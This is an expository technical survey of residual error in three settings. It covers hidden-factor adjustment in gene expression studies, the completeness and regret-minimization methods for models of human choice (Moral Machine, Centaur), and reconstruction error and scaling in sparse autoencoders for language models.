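A shared pattern in the residuals can also be something the investigator would want to know about. Leek and Storey applied SVA to expression data from 112 offspring of a cross between two yeast strains, in which a few places in the genome each influence hundreds or thousands of genes. They did not give SVA the genetic data, but the surrogate variables still removed most of the influence of these places. This made variants that affect a nearby gene easier to detect, and the number found rose from 1,604 to 1,894. Leek and Storey presented this as a success, which it was for anyone studying the nearby variants, but someone studying the widespread influences would have lost the main result.

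Jaffe, Hyde, Leek and colleagues (2015) give a more striking example in *Practical impacts of genomic data "cleaning" on biological discovery*. They used SVA on data from human stem cells that had received different treatments, and specified treatment as the only variable to preserve. One gene on the Y chromosome had been over 256 times more active in cells from males than in cells from females, and SVA removed this difference entirely. The difference remained when they included sex in the model.

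The remedy is to name every effect of interest before looking for surrogate variables, but this doesn't help with an effect nobody has thought of. Jaffe and colleagues therefore warn against exploring "cleaned" data for new findings. An investigator with a new question has to repeat the adjustment on the original data.

### Principal components and PEER

A simpler approach is to adjust for principal components, the main shared patterns in the expression data, computed before removing the effect of the variable of interest. Leek and Storey tried a version of this that left out the component most correlated with disease, and also tried using the residual patterns directly. Neither method was reliable, and sometimes the adjustment caused more bias than it removed.

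Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PCA outperforms popular hidden variable inference methods for molecular QTL mapping*, reached the opposite conclusion for studies that search for genetic variants affecting expression. They compared methods on 362 simulated and 110 real data sets. In the simulations, using principal components identified these variants more accurately than using SVA or PEER. PEER, the most popular method in that field, estimates hidden factors with a Bayesian model. In data from GTEx, a project covering 49 types of human tissue, the PEER factors were almost identical to principal components. Computing the PEER factors took up to 32 hours, compared with less than a minute for principal components.

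The two conclusions are compatible, because a genetic variant usually has a small effect on overall expression while a disease can change hundreds of genes. In the four-gene example, suppose disease raised gene 1 by 4 units and did not change gene 3. The main pattern in the original values of genes 1 to 3 would contain some of the disease effect. Adjusting for this pattern would shrink the effect on gene 1 from 4 to 2.6, and gene 2, which disease does not affect, would seem to fall by 2.1. These errors would occur even though the laboratory processed one healthy and one diseased sample each day.

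*Adjusting for principal components of molecular phenotypes induces replicating false positives* (Dahl, Guillemot and colleagues, 2017) derives the size of this error for small effects. If a variant changes one gene by *a*, the false effect on another gene is roughly −*a* times the product of the two genes' weights in the component. In their data, with 13,120 genes, that product is typically around 0.0001 or less, so a variant that affects a single gene causes little error. When a variable affects many genes, the errors can add up to many false positives. SVA largely avoided them in these simulations because it gives less weight to genes that seem to respond to the variable of interest. But the journal version (Dahl, Guillemot and colleagues, 2019) found that every standard method of this kind could inflate the false positive rate more than tenfold when the hidden factor and the variable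 of interest shared only about 10% of their variance.

Larger samples do not remove this bias. It also reappears in new data, because genes that vary together in one group of people tend to do so in another. A second study that repeats the same adjustment is therefore not an independent check.

The number of discoveries is also not a good guide to how many factors to include. GTEx chose the number of PEER factors that gave the most discoveries. In the eight tissues where GTEx's choice most exceeded the number of components that passed a permutation test, Zhou and colleagues found that 20–40% as many factors gave about as many discoveries. Dahl and colleagues object to the practice more generally, because the false positive rate also depends on the number of factors, so the analyst may be choosing the number that gives the most false positives.

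### Putting a name to a factor

An analyst can remove a hidden factor without knowing what it is. To identify the factor, investigators compare the surrogate variable with laboratory and medical records. *Agonal Factors Distort Gene-Expression Patterns in Human Postmortem Brains* did this for brain samples, using records of the patients' condition around the time of death. Ten of the 16 surrogate variables correlated significantly with at least one recorded condition. One was higher in patients who had undergone surgery and lower in those with an infection. Another was lower in patients with fever, infection or difficulty breathing.

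With so many pairs to compare, some of these matches may be due to chance. It is also normal for one surrogate variable to match several conditions, because Leek and Storey designed the method to estimate the combined effect of all the hidden factors, not each factor separately. If batch and age both affect expression, the first two surrogate variables may each be a different mixture of batch and age. Together they remove both effects, but neither has to correspond to a single cause.

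Even a close match may not identify the cause. Before adjustment, the second principal component in Jaffe and colleagues' stem cell data closely followed the date the laboratory scanned each sample. A date cannot change a measurement by itself, so it probably stands in for something that varied from day to day, but the records did not show what.

A new measurement can be more conclusive. In the same data, expression of the gene *GSTT1* fell into three groups, which suggested that the cells had zero, one or two copies of the gene. Jaffe and colleagues confirmed the copy numbers with DNA measurements for some of the samples. SVA had also removed this difference when treatment was the only variable in the model.

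## Models of human choice: how much of the residual is noise

Even a good theory of human choice leaves large residuals, because two people often value the same gamble differently, and one person may answer the same question differently a week later. The residual therefore mixes regularities that the theory misses with variation that can't be predicted from the question. Economists have developed a way to measure how much of the predictable variation a theory captures, and psychologists have used flexible computer models to find the regularities it misses.

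### The completeness measure

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, compare a theory's error with two benchmarks. One is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The other is the best achievable error, or noise floor. They define

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

If the three errors are 100, 60 and 40, the theory has removed 40 of the 60 units that any theory could remove, so it is 67% complete.

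Researchers estimated the noise floor from experiments in which many people had answered the same questions. They used a "lookup table", which predicts each new answer as the average or most common earlier answer to the same question. The table contains no theory, but with enough answers no rule that uses only the question can do better, so its remaining error is an estimate of the floor.

| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable | Completeness |
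|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games where no action is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with large gains from cooperation | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly best reply to a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the lottery task, 179 students in Zurich put a cash value on each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, predicted these values with a squared error of 68. A better theory using the same inputs could remove only about 3 units of that error. The errors are uncertain by 3 or 4 units, so the 92% is only approximate.

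The theory for games assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. It is equally complete in both sets of games. It predicted the wrong action more often in the first set (49% of the time, compared with 44% in the second) because people's play there was harder to predict.

For the last task, people typed strings of eight heads and tails that were supposed to look random. The theory says that people expect flips to balance out, so they tend to follow heads with tails. It achieves only 14% of the possible improvement in predicting the eighth flip, while a table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieves 59%. The theory therefore misses a lot of structure in inputs it already has.

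A low score is a reason to look for a better theory with the same inputs, and a high score is a reason to look for new inputs. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted their other answers from their group's averages. The estimated floor fell from 65.58 to 55.45, so some of the apparent noise came from stable differences between people.

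A theory can also score highly on completeness just by being flexible enough to fit any answers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends also reporting "restrictiveness", which is higher for theories that fit made-up data badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead tests the predictions a theory makes when its parameter values are drawn without fitting them to training data.

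Lookup tables also need many answers to each question. When there are too few, researchers can use a machine-learning model as the benchmark, but its error may be above the floor. If its error in the first example were 50 instead of 40, the theory would seem to be 80% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues compare their measure to missing heritability, where the benchmark is the disputed estimates from twins. A lookup table seems safer because it uses repeated answers to the same question.

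### Scientific regret minimization

Completeness is a single number, so it cannot show what a theory misses. The largest residuals may not show this either, because in a big data set they can be mostly chance. Suppose that 25 people answer each of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a theory predicts a 50% yes rate for every question. The prediction is correct for 9,900 questions, but the true rate for the other 100 is 65%. The observed rate will differ from the prediction by 30 percentage points or more on about 49 questions, and the prediction is correct for about 40 of those.

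Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed a way around this:

1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to predict the choices in a very large data set.
2. Fit a simple theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the theory differs most from the network's predictions, instead of from the raw choices.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, add it to the theory and repeat.

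The name comes from the idea that a theory should be penalised only for errors it could have avoided. In the example above, suppose the network's own errors follow a bell curve and are typically 3 points. Flagging every gap of more than 10 points would then catch about 95 of the 100 real failures, with only about nine false alarms.

As with the candles, the mean squared residual is the noise plus the mean of (*μ* − *m*)², where *μ* is the true average answer and *m* is the theory's prediction. When the network's predictions, *p*, replace the raw answers, the mean of

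(*p* − *μ*)² + 2(*μ* − *m*)(*p* − *μ*)

replaces the noise. The method helps if this quantity is smaller than the noise, which requires an accurate network and therefore a lot of data.

Nobody can calculate this quantity without knowing *μ*. Agrawal and colleagues considered their data set large enough once the network predicted choices better than the theory did. This is only a rough guide, because it compares the network's error with the theory's error, not with the noise. The noise also depends on how many people answered. If 2,500 people answered a question, their average is accurate to about one percentage point, and the network may well be less accurate than that.

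### The Moral Machine study

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people in over 200 countries whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. They used 15.2 million judgments about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The pedestrians came from twenty types of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs.

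Their starting theory gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if the pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is then

e^(left value) / (e^(left value) + e^(right value)),

so if one side is worth one unit more, 73% of people should save it. The neural network had the same information but did not have to add up values.

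The largest raw residual came from a dilemma with four people in the car's path and a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4% let the car kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%, so Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the data for this dilemma were noisy.

They were probably right to distrust it, but chance cannot explain it. If the true rate were 17%, the result from 649 independent answers would typically vary by about 1.5 points, not 83. A recording fault or one person answering repeatedly seems more likely. The network helped expose the anomaly, but it would also miss a real effect that occurred in only one dilemma.

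The largest gaps between the theory and the network came in dilemmas where the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In the dilemma with the largest gap, the theory predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die and the network predicted 27%, while 30% chose to. The theory's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a separate preference for humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

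Another group of gaps showed a preference for the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied both of these contrasts, along with sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of factors:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
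|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% |

The gain is small because the starting theory was already good. The lookup table's accuracy figure is too high because the table was scored on the same judgments used to build it. The best achievable accuracy is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%. With a coin toss as the naive rule, that range makes the final theory between 88% and 100% complete.

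Since the six contrasts were part of the website's design, finding them was mainly a test of the method. The later rounds suggested three less obvious effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants:

- **Criminals.** People do not extend the preference for humans over animals fully to criminals. Participants saved criminals over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people, and all 18 comparisons were significant.
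- **Children.** People are more forgiving of children who cross illegally on their own than of children who do so with an adult. Ten of the 12 comparisons came out as predicted.
- **Missing signals.** When there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for the person whom people value less, they treat that person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

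These experiments tested the effects independently, but they used the same kind of dilemma, so they do not show that the effects extend to other moral decisions.

### Centaur as a ready-made predictor

The method normally needs a huge data set for each task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) offered a possible way to avoid this. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, gave the actual choices of participants left out of the training a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for existing models designed for particular tasks.

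*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products that four experts of differing reliability have rated good or bad. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a separate network.

The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7, where lower is better. That was a better fit than the three rules in the original study, but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.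 The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting good ratings and following the most reliable expert. This scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

For example, suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. Counting gives each expert a weight of 1 and favours B. Following the best expert means using weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which favours A. Someone who relies 90% on the second rule and 10% on counting has combined weights of about 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21, so A wins by 1.21 to 1.09.

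The researchers concluded that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. But the combination is itself a weighted sum of the ratings, and they had rejected only a version with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The improvement in fit is real, but a blend of two rules and a single set of steeper weights predict the same choices, so choices alone cannot show which one a person uses. Evidence about which ratings people look at first might help.

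### Criticisms of Centaur

Many of Centaur's critics make a similar point about the model as a whole. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence of similar mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks a theory, though it considers Psych-101 a valuable resource. *Science* (2025) reported that critics also pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall more digits than people can.

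The *Nature* paper partly anticipates the objection about theory by describing the next step as turning the model into a unified theory. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published version makes more modest claims than the preprint.

Studies disagree more directly about whether Centaur behaves like a person when it responds to its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. Binz and colleagues simulated three experiments this way and found that the results resembled human behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports systematic differences from human data in its own simulations, which include a task where the better option changes partway through. A model that predicts each next choice well can still drift from human behaviour in such simulations, because it no longer has a participant's real past choices to correct it.

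Scientific regret minimization needs only accurate predictions, so Centaur could be useful for it even if it works nothing like a mind. The more serious problem for this purpose is that Centaur's predictions may be a poor estimate of the predictable part of human choices.

### When the predictor is wrong

Comparing the theory with the predictor won't reveal a regularity that both miss. It can also show a gap where the theory is right, if the predictor has learned a quirk of its training data. Agrawal and colleagues mention neural networks for medical images that had learned to use details specific to particular hospitals. They think having a person interpret the gaps helps guard against this, but people can also find plausible explanations for false patterns.

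A predictor may also have information that the theory lacks. In two experiments, Centaur substantially exceeded the estimated best performance possible from the question alone, which it could do because it also receives each participant's earlier answers. When it predicted each answer separately, without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated limit. A gap between a theory and Centaur could therefore come from a participant's habits, and a theory that matched Centaur on separate questions could still miss about half of what is predictable from the question alone.

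Researchers can reduce the first problem by giving the theory and the predictor the same inputs. They need new data to find out whether a particular gap is real, as in the experiments on criminals and children. In the product-choice study, researchers tested the revised rule only on the same choices that had suggested it.

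## Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that describes another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable, such as text in French or a mention of a dog. The sum rarely matches the activation exactly. In large language models, SAEs often leave between a fifth and a third of the variation in the activations unexplained. This residual could contain features the SAE missed, structure that a sparse sum describes badly, or errors the SAE introduces.

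### How an SAE works

Write *x* for an activation. The SAE computes a vector *z*, with one entry for each of its latents, and rebuilds the activation from it:

*z* = *σ*(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one latent, and that latent's entry in *z* is how much of that direction to add. Training fits the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function *σ* sets most entries of *z* to zero. Its three common versions are ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero; TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest; and JumpReLU, which keeps those above a learned threshold.

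Training minimises the squared length of *x* − *x̂*. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also need a penalty on active latents, while TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents directly. Without such a limit, an SAE could use as many active latents as the activation has dimensions and copy any activation without finding any structure in it.

The error vector is *e* = *x* − *x̂*, the activation minus its reconstruction. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and that only one latent can be active. The activation (3, 4) is exactly five times (0.6, 0.8), so the error is zero. For (5, 2), the best reconstruction is five times (1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2). The squared length of this error is 4, about 14% of the activation's squared length of 29.

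Over many activations, the usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of |*x* − *x̂*|² / mean of |*x* − *x̄*|²,

where *x̄* is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0.

A low FVU does not show that the latents match the network's features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving an activation with a strength of 0.2 in the stronger feature's direction. The SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly, but it assigns 0.2 to the stronger feature and 0 to the other, which is wrong for both.

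### Several meanings of "dark matter"

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the term "dark matter" from astronomy in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) to describe features too rare for SAEs to find. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But the company's language model, Claude, also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reasoned that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there must be at least a hundred times as many features left to find.

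A few months later, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used the phrase in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* for a different quantity, the unexplained variance in activations. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A feature that is active on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the variance, so an SAE could miss most of a network's features and still have a low FVU.

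Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list three quantities that people have reported under this name:

| What people measured | Model | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% explained |
| Influence passing through the error nodes of a circuit explanation | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts for which researchers found the explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

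These figures have different denominators, so nobody can convert one into another or average them into a single share of the network that remains unexplained.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked whether SAE errors have structure that a simple model can predict. They took existing SAEs for three open language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through them. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

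One regression predicted the size of the error, measured as its squared length, from the activation. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size across the SAEs tested, although it was less accurate in the first and last few layers. Predictions from the token alone, the length of the activation or the number of active latents were much worse, except that the token did better in the first few layers.

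A linear formula can predict the error's squared length if the error consists of missing features that point at right angles to one another, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. Suppose there are two such features, with strengths 2 and 3. When both are present, the squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3 and adding the results also gives 13, and the same formula gives 4 or 9 when only one is present. The result is therefore what we would expect if errors were largely missing features, although other structures could produce it too.

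The other main regression predicted the error vector itself, coordinate by coordinate. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance, with less explained for SAEs that had more latents or had more of them active.

This could not happen in an ordinary least-squares regression, because the residuals are never correlated with an included variable. SAEs have no such guarantee, because the limit on active latents prevents an SAE from using everything in the activation. Its errors can therefore still depend on the activation in a simple way. In the two-dimensional example, the error of (0, 2) is the second coordinate of the activation.

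SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, and this shrinkage can explain only part of why a linear formula predicts the errors. The reconstructions for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the activations. An SAE that always returned 0.9*x* would have an error of 0.1*x*, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. But the predicted errors would then point in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine of 1, and Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5.

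### The part that does not shrink

The regression splits each error vector into a part that is linear in the activation and a remainder that Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. They compared SAEs with different numbers of latents but about the same number of active ones. In layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, adding latents reduced the linear part while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though they had too few SAEs to be sure.

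For layer 20, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317.

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It approaches 18.6% but never goes below it.

Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by the same constant for every token. The predictions were good, though less so for SAEs that differed more in size. A developer could therefore predict which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct poorly before training it.

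### Do the linear and nonlinear parts differ?

A regression will split any set of errors into a predicted part and a remainder, so the split means little unless the two parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether they do.

They first tried to predict the size of each part from the activation, across 329 SAEs. The linear part's size was more predictable, which fits the idea that it contains more features the SAE has not learned.

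They then took one SAE with 16,000 latents, chosen because the linear and nonlinear parts of its errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, then used the descriptions to predict when those latents would be active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for latents from the linear part.

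Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one layer of one model. Both new SAEs also left more than half of their target unexplained. If the linear part consisted mainly of features that a larger dictionary would capture, one might have expected the new SAE to do much better on it.

Finally, Engels and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of the error, and measured how much of the language model's lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore matters to the model's predictions, even though new latents barely reduce it.

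To explain the pattern, they proposed that an SAE's error has three components:

- features that the SAE has not learned;
- a dense component of the activation, which no small set of directions can describe;
- error that the SAE introduces by getting the directions or strengths of its learned features slightly wrong.

They suggested that the linear part consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

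Nobody knows the true components of a real activation, so they checked this on artificial ones. They used an SAE's outputs as the activations, since they knew which latents had produced those outputs. They removed some latents to imitate missing features. They also added random noise, either to the activations to imitate dense structure or to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced one.

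The same check failed on activations built from random directions, where the estimated nonlinear part changed with the number of features removed even without added noise. Language model activations may resemble SAE outputs more than they resemble random sums, but relying on this is slightly circular, since the question is what activations contain that SAE outputs lack.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The outputs of SAEs for the preceding components of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and at most about 10% of the total error. These gains are modest, but a researcher tracing a computation through several layers could use the predictions to attribute some of the error to known latents.

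### What the linear split does not establish

Shi and colleagues caution that the figure of 15–72% is an average over coordinates. Some coordinates vary much more than others, so the figure may not equal the share of total error that the regression predicts. They also note that predicting an error does not make it an interpretable feature, and that the remainder is only what a linear formula failed to predict, so it may not be nonlinear in any deeper sense.

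An ordinary feature can end up in the nonlinear part of the error. Suppose that two rare, independent features have equal variance and share one dimension, where one increases the activation and the other decreases it. If the SAE has learned only the first, its error is almost exactly the second. A linear function of the activation explains only half of the variance in that error, because the activation depends equally on both features. The other half counts as nonlinear, although the missing feature is a single direction that a better SAE could learn.

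Networks are thought to store many more features than they have dimensions, so this kind of overlap is probably common. But if missing features made up much of the nonlinear part of the error, that part should shrink as SAEs grow and learn more of them. It stayed nearly constant in the middle layers, which is the best evidence that it is mostly something else. The evidence is weaker for the layers where it did shrink.

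### The constant in the scaling law

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had already found signs of a floor in much larger SAEs. At the AI company OpenAI, they trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and fitted the error to the number of latents *n* and the number of active latents *k*:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*).

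With 32 active latents, this simplifies to about 1.49*n*^−0.163 + 0.20. The predicted FVU is 36% for a million latents and 30% for 16 million. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. The second term does not depend on *n*, and allowing more active latents lowers it only slightly, to 0.18 for *k* = 128.

Gao and colleagues call the second term irreducible loss, and say they did not initially expect it. It is a constant extrapolated from the SAEs they trained, not a proven limit on sparse descriptions. As they point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active latent, though it would explain nothing. The term is also not a noise floor in the usual sense, because an SAE's input is the same activation it has to rebuild. No part of the target is unpredictable, and a network without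 the sparsity limit could copy it exactly. There are at least three competing explanations for the constant.

**Dense structure.** Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise. As a control, Shi and colleagues trained SAEs on purely random data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the model's real activations. Sixteen times as many latents would thus reduce the error by about 10% on random data and by about half on real activations. A noisy component would look almost constant over the range of sizes anyone has tried, so noise could produce the constant, but the control doesn't show that the activations contain any. Dense structure could also be something the network uses rather than noise.

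**Curved features.** Some features are not single directions. For example, researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with evenly spaced latents but can use only one at a time. Eight latents leave 5.0% of the squared length unexplained on average, and 16 leave 1.3%. The error keeps falling towards zero as latents are added, so curvature alone does not imply a constant, as Shi and colleagues also note. Four latents would reconstruct the circle perfectly if two could be active at once.

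The greater danger may be that curved features use up latents, since an SAE could reduce its error by covering a common curve more and more finely instead of learning rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how SAEs divide their latents between such curves and other features, and asks whether this could worsen the dark matter problem. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues fitted their law at only one layer of GPT-4, and relates how SAEs scale at different layers to the geometry of each layer's activations.

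Some reconstruction error may arise because the SAE is poor at finding the right latents and strengths. Many latents can stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it, though they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

Better training may not be enough, however. Cui and colleagues proved that a simplified SAE, with no offsets and the same weights for encoding and decoding, generally can't recover the true features even at its best, unless those features are extremely sparse. In one example, three features point 120° apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE assigns the first a strength of 0.3 and the others zero. This leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length as error, even though the activation has no noise or curvature and the dictionary contains every direction needed.

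Engels and colleagues' slower search tests part of this explanation, because it can correct the encoder's bad choices but not a bad dictionary. The search hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error, so the encoder alone is probably not the main cause.

Their results suggest that the constant has more than one source. For layer 20, the fitted curve levels off above the roughly constant nonlinear part, so some linearly predictable error should remain however large the SAE becomes. They attribute the remaining linear error to dense structure and the nonlinear part to introduced error. The exact split is unreliable because it depends on extrapolating two fitted lines far beyond the sizes of existing SAEs.

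### How much harm do the errors do?

To measure how much the errors matter to the network, which the FVU does not show, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and run the rest of the network on them. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with their largest SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

By a more common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. This measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting every activation to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues consider the comparison with training compute more natural.

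The choice of baseline also decided a dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared each SAE error with a random error of the same size, made by moving the original activation the same distance in a random direction. In every layer, the SAE errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological because the SAEs seemed to lose precisely the information that the model needed.

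Engels and colleagues summarise two replies, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and one by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim. Both used the difference between two randomly chosen activations as the baseline, instead of a random direction. Compared with this baseline, the SAE's errors were no longer unusually harmful.

This is probably because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the network responds mainly to the directions in which they vary. Suppose that an activation has 768 dimensions but nearly all its variation lies in 50 of them. A random change has, on average, only 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, so most of the change has little effect. The difference between two real activations lies almost entirely in those 50 dimensions, and most of an SAE's error presumably does too.

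The reply seems right about what Gurnee's comparison measured. SAE errors are still harmful, because replacing part of an activation with part of an unrelated one is damaging. The corrected conclusion is that SAE errors are large and do about as much harm as other realistic errors of the same size.

The size of an error is still only a rough guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Dan Braun and colleagues on the direction with the most variance at one point in a network. Scrambling it had no effect on the network's output after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two. Reducing the FVU can therefore mean explaining variance that doesn't affect the output.

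### Training a second SAE on the errors

If the residual contains missing features, an SAE trained on it should find them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried this for specialised text, on which general SAEs do badly. Their method, SAE Boost, leaves the original SAE unchanged. A second SAE receives the same activation but learns to predict the first one's error, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active at a time.

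They compared it with two alternatives on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese language model. One added 1,024 new latents to the original SAE and trained only those. The other retrained the whole SAE on the specialised text. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the average number of active latents in brackets:

| Text | Original SAE | SAE Boost | New latents added | Fully retrained |
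|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% (47) | 71.6% (52) | 72.6% (56) | 83.7% (50) |
| Russian | 45.5% (57) | 72.5% (62) | 74.1% (71) | 82.9% (50) |
| UN debates | 69.3% (56) | 77.4% (61) | 77.4% (64) | 85.0% (50) |

SAE Boost halved the unexplained variance on Russian text and reduced the language model's prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted from 4.72 to 2.06. The original SAE was trained mostly on English text, so much of its error on Russian consisted of features that an SAE can learn.

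SAE Boost also changed performance on general text by less than 1%, whereas full retraining reduced the variance explained there from 72% to between 45% and 52%. But when Koriagin and colleagues trained the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

Most of the gain seems to come from extra latents and relevant text, and little from fitting the residual. Simply adding latents worked as well or slightly better on the specialised text, but it led to more active latents and a slightly worse fit to general text. This is not surprising, because if the old latents stay fixed, minimising the combined SAE's error is nearly the same as fitting the old SAE's error. The main difference is that the new latents can compete with the old ones to be active.

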